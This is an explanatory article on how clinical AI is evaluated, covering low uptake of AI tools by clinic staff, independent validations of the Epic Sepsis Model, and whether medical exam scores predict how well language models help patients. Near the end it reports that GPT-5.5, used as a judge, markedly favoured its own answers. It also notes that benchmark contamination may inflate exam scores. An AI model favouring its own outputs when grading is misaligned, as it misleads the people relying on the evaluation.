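The radiologists in that experiment looked at the predictions, but staff at an eye clinic in Beijing largely stopped using the software. *Chinese Clinic Uses AI on Real Ophthalmology Patients* (Parker, 2026) reports that the AI-Agent Augmented Tsinghua Eye Clinic (AI-TEC) has been running since November 2025. Its designers built AI into every stage of a visit instead of adding a single program to the existing routine. For example, one part collects symptoms before the appointment, and another combines information about the eyes to support the diagnosis. Ophthalmologists remain involved throughout.

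The clinic's image reader did poorly at first. It had been trained on almost 27,000 photographs, many of them low-quality and incompletely labeled. Ophthalmologists then supplied 1,426 good photographs with correct labels, and its AUC rose to more than 0.93 (Nield, 2026, *China Just Let AI Run an Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened*, citing the team's paper in *Nature Medicine*).

Despite the better accuracy, staff had mostly stopped using the AI tools five months after the launch. They used them in only 41 of 1,113 examinations that month, or 3.7%. The software required too many clicks and too much typing. The team made it faster and simpler, and the next month staff used it in 259 of 1,126 examinations, or 23%.

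The simpler design is the most likely reason for the increase, but as Parker notes, the comparison does not prove it. The researchers had just begun to focus on the problem, and staff may have tried the new version out of curiosity. A single month is too short to show whether the increase lasted, and staff still did not use the tools in more than three-quarters of examinations.

Doctors may have had another reason to ignore the software. It checks images for a particular disease, whereas a doctor usually starts from a complaint such as blurred vision, so a correct answer about glaucoma may not be what the doctor needs at that moment.

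Use also fell in an emergency department that tried SHAKED, a system that uses several language models to advise doctors. The study, *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026), followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. But patients stayed for an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with the system, a difference that could be due to chance.

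Doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Within shifts, the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue, which plausibly explains the decline within a shift, though crowding or a growing backlog of patients could have the same effect. Fatigue explains the decline over four weeks less well, because doctors presumably started each shift rested. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases the system could help with. Their odds of using it were about three times as high when a case involved a radiology consultation, so they had not simply given up on it.

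Low use also makes a tool's benefits harder to detect. If SHAKED had shortened a patient's stay by 20 minutes whenever doctors used it, and they had used it for half their patients, the average stay in that unit would have fallen by only 10 minutes. The result cannot rule out a benefit for the patients whose doctors used it. But for a hospital deciding whether to buy the system, the average across all patients is the relevant figure, unless the hospital can get doctors to use it more.

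## Why did a widely used sepsis model miss two-thirds of cases at one hospital system?

The Epic Sepsis Model runs automatically inside the patient-record software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals, whereas doctors had to choose to open the AI tools in the Beijing clinic and the emergency department. It recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and alerts staff when the risk looks high. Fierce Healthcare reported that 170 Epic customers, with hundreds of hospitals between them, used the model in 2021. That June, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation.

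### What the model takes in and puts out

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, and studies link earlier treatment to lower mortality. But the early signs, such as a fast pulse and shortness of breath, have many other causes. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that doctors can be certain about sepsis afterwards, but "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear". An alarm is therefore most useful if it arrives before the doctor has recognized sepsis.

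Epic released the first version of its model in 2018, after fitting it to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It is a logistic regression, which is much simpler than the networks that classify X-rays:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here p is the estimated risk of sepsis. Each x is a fact from the patient's record, such as age, heart rate, a laboratory result, or whether the patient has received an antibiotic. Each β is the fitted weight for that fact. The fitting procedure penalised large weights, which limits overfitting.

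The software produces a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital decides which score triggers an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan chose 6, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

### What the Michigan researchers found

Wong's team examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of these, or about 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan's threshold, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%. The table shows these results as counts per 1,000 hospitalisations.

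| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The model missed 44 of the 66 sepsis cases. It flagged 181 patients, of whom 22 had sepsis and 159 were false alarms. About 12 of 181 randomly chosen patients would have had sepsis, so the model found only about ten more cases than random selection would have.

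The sepsis model classified about 80% of patients correctly, less than the 93% that a hospital would get by never raising an alarm. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) gave the figure as 63%, but it misread the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk.

A correct alert adds little if the doctor is already treating the patient. The researchers therefore counted the septic patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began. There were 183, or 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases. Several news reports wrongly described the 7% as the share of clinicians' missed cases that the model caught. For a hospital, it is more useful to compare the 183 patients with the 6,971 hospitalisations that the model flagged. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged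 patients to find each one.

### Epic's reply

Epic told Jercich in its defence that the model, used in real time, would probably have identified the same 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed. This is reasonable because sepsis is so dangerous that a hospital might accept many false alarms to catch a few more cases. But the study used old records, so it could not show whether doctors would have acted on the alerts.

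The company also objected to the threshold, saying that a score of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses would need a higher one. But 6 was within Epic's recommended range. Raising the threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases. EHRIntelligence describes another study in which higher thresholds had this effect and also made late detection worse. A different threshold could not have improved the AUC either.

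Epic objected more generally that the researchers had left out the tuning that a hospital must do before using the model. The company's statement discussed the choice of threshold, which does not affect AUC. The objection would be stronger if Epic had meant refitting the model to local patients, which can improve AUC, but the company introduced local refitting with the model's second version.

Epic also cited a University of Colorado Health study in which the model was more accurate than the hospital system's existing warning score. Both findings can be true, since a model can be more accurate than an older score and still miss most cases.

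### When does sepsis begin?

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's probably comes from how each group defined sepsis, which no single test can diagnose. Epic's developers relied on billing codes and dated each case from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong's team counted patients as having sepsis if they met the CDC's surveillance definition, or if they had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with signs of inflammation and organ damage within six hours of each other. The team then evaluated the model using only its scores from before sepsis began.

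Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at 9:00, the patient meets the clinical criteria for sepsis at 10:00, and the model raises an alert at 11:00. Researchers who identify sepsis cases from billing records and accept alerts at any time would count this alert as a success if the hospital billed for sepsis, and as a false alarm if it didn't. Researchers who ignore scores after 10:00 would count the case as a miss.

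Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. But a hospital buying an early warning system wants to know how well it works before doctors recognise the illness, and Michigan's test came closer to measuring that.

The time limit alone can change the result greatly. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments in 2023, also with a threshold of 6. They calculated the first version's accuracy over two periods:

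| | Sepsis within six hours of the alert | Sepsis at any time during the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 14.7% | 41.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The alerts were the same in both columns. Even the 14.7% sensitivity is too high, because the calculation counts 1,703 flagged patients whose sepsis fell outside the six hours as not having sepsis. Counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity to about 10%. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

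Clinical criteria can also date the onset of sepsis too late. Many newer models use the international definition, Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and a marked decline in organ function. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicted Sepsis-3 onset two hours ahead could therefore alert staff five hours after they would have wanted to start treatment. Sepsis is probably easier to recognise in a written case than on a busy ward, so the real difference may be smaller.

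### Clues from the doctor's own orders

A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. The order goes into the patient's record, where it can raise the model's score. Researchers call this leakage because the data used to make the prediction already contains information about the answer. Models that looked for collapsed lungs similarly relied on the chest drains used to treat them. "It's essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing," Singh said of Epic's model (quoted in Tech Brew, 2021).

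Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They treated four kinds of order as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood), and a lactate test, which can show that tissues are short of oxygen. They then recalculated the first version's accuracy using only scores from before particular events.

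| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before fluids | 0.61 | – | 8% |
| Before antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 | – | – |
| Before a blood culture | 0.53 | – | 6% |
| Before a blood culture or lactate test | 0.49 | – | – |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

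In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. A model can therefore predict the official onset and still give the doctor no new information. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspected that the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

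Leakage does not explain the whole decline. The researchers also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they moved the cut-off from the official onset to the doctor's first order, the simple model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Early prediction is harder for any model because the record contains less information. The simple model lost 0.09 without using orders, so leakage may account for only about 0.06 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost at this stage.

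The scoring method may also have lowered the last figures in the table. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay for patients without sepsis was 86 hours. Those without sepsis therefore had many more chances to get a high score by luck, which could push the AUC below 0.5. The results are strong evidence that the first version gave Michigan's doctors little or no early warning, but weaker evidence that it was worse than guessing.

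### Could a late alert still help?

Even when a doctor suspects sepsis, the patient may wait for antibiotics. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, tested Epic's model in its emergency department by randomly assigning patients to standard sepsis care with or without alerts to doctors and pharmacists. MetroHealth and ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* both reported that patients whose alerts were visible to staff received antibiotics significantly faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

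The trial is better evidence about how patients fare than any AUC. It does not contradict the Michigan findings, because a pharmacist who sees an alert might speed up a treatment that the doctor has already ordered. But the trial tested the alerts and the pharmacists' involvement together, so it cannot show how much the model contributed. The Hospitalist reported that in another emergency department, many alerts came after doctors had ordered antibiotics, and that the researchers found no consistent improvement.

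### Why accuracy varied between hospitals

The model may also have been more accurate in Cleveland than in Michigan. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients, and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. Someone with advanced cancer may already have an abnormal pulse and blood count, so a new infection changes the record less.

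Michigan's main hospital treats many complicated cases, which may partly explain the model's low score there. Nine hospitals are too few to show which of these factors matters most, since hospitals with many cancer patients also tend to have more sepsis.

The researchers thought the model might be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. But sepsis is rarer there, so a larger share of alerts would be false. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity as at Michigan, its positive predictive value would fall from 12% to about 4% at a hospital where 2% of patients had sepsis.

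### More alerts during the pandemic

A hospital's patients can also change within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases with the three weeks after.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
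| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of their healthier patients. That would raise the share of patients with alerts but not the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the share would have reached only about 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from patients with higher scores, many of whom were presumably seriously ill with COVID-19.

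Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the additional alerts may have identified patients who were deteriorating. But hospitals had designed their responses to the alerts for bacterial sepsis, and these may not suit patients with a viral disease.

False alarms can wear staff down in ordinary times too. Anand Habib, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the 2021 Michigan study, described a patient whose lung disease caused breathlessness and a fast pulse. The software flagged him for possible sepsis two or three times a day, MedCity News reported. Habib thought the repeated warnings distressed the nurses, who wondered whether they were failing the patient.

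### How accurate is the revised model?

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new model adds the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can refit it to their own records. Epic also replaced its old definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, which it said had not existed when it developed the first model (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

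That is plausible, because the original data came from 2013 to 2015, as Healthcare Innovation reported. But experts published Sepsis-3 in 2016, two years before Epic released the first version of its model, so Epic had time to test the model against the new definition.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test of the second version. It covered 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, all of which had refitted the model to their own patients. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

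| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before doctors suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Typical warning before doctors suspected sepsis | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

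The second version outperformed the first, which ran in the background on the same patients and had a lower AUC at every site, ranging from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor's first relevant order, so it relied much less on clues from treatment. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent results.

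Performance still depended about as much on the hospital as on the model's version. The old model had a higher AUC at its best site than the new one did at Michigan. Thresholds also varied, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

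The 60% also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who became septic in that time. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If the removed cases count as misses, the model caught about 42% of all cases there. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that doctors needed no alert.

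Another reason for caution is that staff could see the new model's alerts during the study. Sepsis-3 partly depends on whether doctors order cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help create the diagnosis it had predicted. Wong and colleagues think this had little effect because sepsis rates did not change and all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version.

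The high AUC that Tuttle and colleagues found at Tufts Medicine in Boston supports them, because the model ran silently there and its alerts could not influence anyone. But Tuttle and colleagues calculated it from one score per hospitalisation, which favoured the model. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis typically left within about five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm.

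That helps explain why the AUC was only 0.62 when they counted every prediction. Another reason may be that Tufts used the standard version without refitting it. Tuttle and colleagues cite another hospital system where a locally trained version scored 0.84 on a similar test. The two systems had different patients, but the results suggest Epic was right about the value of local tuning, at least for the second version.

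Even a locally trained model can raise many false alarms. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a study of one health system in the northeastern United States, found a high false-positive rate. The model's accuracy and how much warning it gave also varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

Hospitals often try to reduce the alert burden by muting a patient's alerts for several hours after one fires. In the four-system study, an eight-hour pause substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. At Tufts, a simulated eight-hour pause lowered the AUC for individual predictions further, to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on, and muting can then hide a later, useful alert. A hospital should therefore test its muting rule along with the model.

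Neither study measured whether the second version helped patients, although researchers have linked some other sepsis alerts to lower mortality. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

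## Do exam scores predict how well language models advise people?

The Epic Sepsis Model predicts a single condition, so researchers could check its predictions against records of who developed sepsis. A language model can answer almost any medical question, but few of those questions have a recorded answer. Developers have therefore relied heavily on medical exams, which have an answer key.

### What an exam question measures

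The most widely used exam benchmark, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions based on the US Medical Licensing Examination. An invented question of this kind might read:

> A 34-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with a severe headache that began suddenly an hour ago. She has vomited twice. Her neck is stiff and bright light hurts her eyes. Her temperature is normal. What is the most likely diagnosis?
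>
> (A) Migraine (B) Subarachnoid haemorrhage (C) Bacterial meningitis (D) Tension headache

The answer is B, bleeding around the brain, because the headache began suddenly and the normal temperature makes meningitis less likely. The writer of such a question has already picked out the facts that matter and included the right diagnosis among the options. A woman at home with the same headache might call it terrible and never mention that it began suddenly.

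Frontier models now get nearly all such questions right. In April 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard scored 96.5%, 96.4% and 96.4%; a pass is about 60%. The top model was o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. The test could no longer separate new models from old ones, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new releases.

Models may have earned some of these marks from memory, because their training text can include the test questions and answers, a problem known as contamination. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, checked 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria and found that the designers often did little to prevent contamination. Many benchmarks were also far removed from clinical practice, and few tested whether a model recognises when it is unsure.

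### Do models with better exam scores do better clinical work?

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 published studies of clinical tasks. They compared how the models ranked on each task with how they ranked on MedQA. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.59. None of the other 14 benchmarks they tried had a higher correlation with the clinical tasks. Medical benchmarks correlated more closely with one another, at 0.79 on average.

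A correlation of 0.59 is high enough to help a hospital rule out weak models. The correlation was lower for extracting information from records, for managing patients' care overall, and for communicating with patients, which is most of what a public health chatbot does.

The correlation of 0.59 may also overstate how well exam scores predict clinical performance, because two-thirds of the "clinical" results came from multiple-choice questions. But a typical task compared only three or four models, and the resulting noise could hide a stronger relationship. With three models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5. The models ranged from small free ones to GPT-4o, so the figure is little help in choosing between two models that both score 96%.

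### Tests on real medical text

Doctors' notes are full of abbreviations and non-standard expressions that exam writers leave out. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from hospital records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 92 on US licensing questions, got 44.2 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 44.8, the highest score when models were given no worked examples. Mass General Brigham's press release, *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, mistakenly credits one model with both the 92 and the 44.8.

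The contrast looks dramatic, but the two scores are not on the same scale. BRIDGE's overall score averages different measures for very different tasks:

| Type of task | Best score without examples |
|---|---|
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | 87.6 |
| Sorting texts into categories, such as diagnoses | 70.9 |
| Finding symptoms, diseases and tests in a text | 49.4 |
| Summarising notes | 34.7 |
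| Answering health questions | 18.4 |
| Assigning standard medical codes | 9.9 |

A model that cannot assign billing codes may still give good advice. Unclear instructions probably caused some of the low scores. Five worked examples helped 91 of the 95 models and raised Gemini 1.5 Pro from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score. Wu and colleagues had no doctors' scores for comparison, so it is hard to know how good 55.5 is.

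Newer models still have trouble with long records. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a test of reasoning over long and fragmented medical files, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, at 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 41.7%. The company Wisedocs based the benchmark on the work of people who review insurance and healthcare claims, so it doesn't directly test advice to patients either.

Another way to test models is to reveal a case in stages, as it would unfold in a clinic. Researchers at Mass General Brigham tested 21 models this way on 29 cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Mass General Brigham reported that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest overall score, at 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash the lowest, at 64%. But the researchers supplied the facts at each stage, so the models did not have to get them from a worried person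 who might not know which ones mattered.

### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford included members of the public in their test of language models. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, and agreed on where each patient should seek care. Four other doctors, who did not know what the first three had decided, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

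Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each read one or two medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

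| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right place for care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right place for care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

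The control group was more likely than the people with models to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with models named one, then about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right place to seek care. Overall, people chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. The models averaged 56.3% on their own, so a person who always followed their advice would still have gone to the wrong place in more than four cases out of ten.

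### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out facts the model needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked, because patients often do not know which details are important.

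The models also made mistakes. One gave a user part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Others gave too much weight to a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, or added wrong suggestions to a correct answer after the user gave more information.

In the most alarming example, two people given the haemorrhage scenario both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistency, but only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. That may explain the different replies, but GPT-4o should still have at least asked the first person how the headache started, because it was severe and came with a stiff neck.

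Even when a model named the right condition, users often left it out of their answers, and more correct suggestions were lost at this stage than before it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. That is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random, which suggests that users struggled to tell which condition was most likely.

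Some users judged the advice by its tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". People who had used GPT-4o did worse than the control group at naming conditions, but they were more willing to recommend language models for medical purposes. A developer that relied on user satisfaction would therefore have missed the problem.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed it

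The researchers checked whether MedQA scores could have predicted these results. They compared each model's score on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios with its users' accuracy, and found that the two were largely unrelated. The models' scores were higher than their users' accuracy in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

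Some scenarios had few matching questions, including six about tinnitus and ten about subarachnoid haemorrhage, so those exam marks are imprecise and could hide a weak relationship. The comparison is also mainly between topics, whereas Kim and Yoon compared models. A model with better exam marks may well give better advice on average, even if its marks on gallstone questions do not predict how people with gallstones will fare. But no exam question requires a model to draw out a symptom someone hasn't mentioned or persuade them to act on its advice.

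Simulated patients seem a better substitute, because they hold a conversation. The team ran 300 conversations in which they instructed GPT-4o to play someone with no medical knowledge and consult one of the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time.

The drop from 94.9% to 60.7% in the simulation suggested that conversation reduces accuracy, and a developer could have run this test cheaply. But the simulation greatly underestimated the loss and poorly predicted which scenarios would give people trouble. Its results were only weakly related to those of real users for choosing care, and not at all for naming conditions.

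One reason is that the simulated patients were too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. Real people differ in what they notice, how they describe it and whom they trust. GPT-4o's replies also probably reflect medical knowledge about which symptoms matter, even when it is instructed to lack that knowledge.

### How far do these results apply today?

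The models in the trial date from 2024, and much stronger ones are now available. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on benchmarks but think it unclear whether their users would do better. The old models already named conditions 95% of the time on their own, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped people name them. Improvement there would have to come from asking better questions and giving clearer advice, which newer models may do. The models' judgement about where to seek care also had plenty of room to improve. Finding out how much has changed would require repeating the trial with current models.

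A more recent study, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), compares Doctorina, a product made for patients, with physicians and frontier models, each of which conducts a consultation in Polish. Doctorina combines language models with separate components for clinical reasoning, talking to the patient and writing the final answer. Testing the whole product makes sense because the added software can change how a model behaves. But the study evaluates the diagnosis and plan that each system produces, while the Oxford trial evaluated what the person concluded, so a chatbot could excel in this study and still leave its users confused.

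Another objection is that the participants were acting. They earned £2.25 each and were in no danger, so they may have typed less and read less carefully than someone in pain. A sick person can also answer questions about symptoms that a written scenario leaves out. But the scenarios also made the task easier by listing the symptoms in writing. The control group was acting too, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the percentages.

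People in the control group could search the web, and most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's. The trial therefore shows that these chatbots were no better than what people already had, not that they were worse than no help. Comparing chatbots with what people already use is more helpful to a health service that is thinking of offering one. A repeat today would need a different control group, because search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links.

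The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, so a longer list was more likely to be correct. Users listed few conditions, and if the models listed more when they worked alone, that explains part of their lead. List length can't explain why users left so many correct suggestions from the conversations out of their final answers.

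### General models or specialised tools?

Doctors know which symptoms to mention, so their questions to a language model are usually better than a patient's. Doctors can also choose between general models and tools built for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence, which uses the medical literature to answer questions. By the company's own estimate, 40% of physicians use it. Two studies from June 2026 ranked the two types in opposite orders.

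Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, compared three general models with OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the results for MedQA and for HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025:

| | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
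| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

The general models also did better than the specialised tools on 100 real questions from clinicians. The specialised tools did about as well as the AI summary in Google's search results.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), Feng, Patel and colleagues asked doctors to choose between pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three general models. OpenEvidence came first on accuracy, clinical usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking. On accuracy, its wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. But against Claude Opus 4.8, doctors rated OpenEvidence more accurate in 38.1% of comparisons, so in most cases they preferred Claude or saw no difference.

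| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real questions | Clinicians using ChatGPT | Doctors using OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Graders | 12 doctors at one institution | 149 doctors in 36 states, matched to questions by specialty |
| Grading method | Each answer scored separately | Two answers compared |
| Ranked first | General models | OpenEvidence |

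Each winner had the advantage of answering questions from its own users. Doctors may take different kinds of question to ChatGPT and to OpenEvidence, and a company can tune its product to the questions its users ask. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the studies also disagreed on questions from HealthBench, which both used. On those questions, OpenEvidence finished well behind the general models at NYU, but doctors in the other study rated it more accurate than its rivals by 14.1 points.

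The grading is a likely cause of that disagreement. At NYU, a panel of three AI models marked the HealthBench answers. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that peer reviewers objected that general models had trained on the benchmark's answers and might favour one another. When Feng and colleagues used AI models as judges, GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own answers. But the AI judges generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, so self-preference alone would not reverse the ranking.

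NYU added the 100 real questions in response to the reviewers and had doctors rate the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that this approach favours general models because they are more fluent. In the other study, two of the five criteria concerned sources, which suits a tool built to cite the literature. Answer length also mattered. GPT-5.5, which came last, gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, but OpenEvidence still won on accuracy when its answer was shorter.

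Doctors' preferences are also a rough measure. In the study by Feng and colleagues, two specialists who read the same pair of answers often came to different conclusions. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the criteria and 0.09 for ease of checking.

People have questioned the role of money in both studies. In the one that favoured OpenEvidence, the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors. However, none of the researchers had ties to the company, and they analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 doctors and 149 completed the survey, about half of whom had accounts with the company. The doctors without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence's answers, but by a smaller margin.

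OpenEvidence in turn accused the NYU team of hiding a conflict of interest. It claimed the researchers had asked for access to its system to help build a competing product, and that it had refused. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results. The doctors in both studies did not know which system had written each answer, so a financial interest is more likely to have affected the choice of questions and criteria than the individual ratings.

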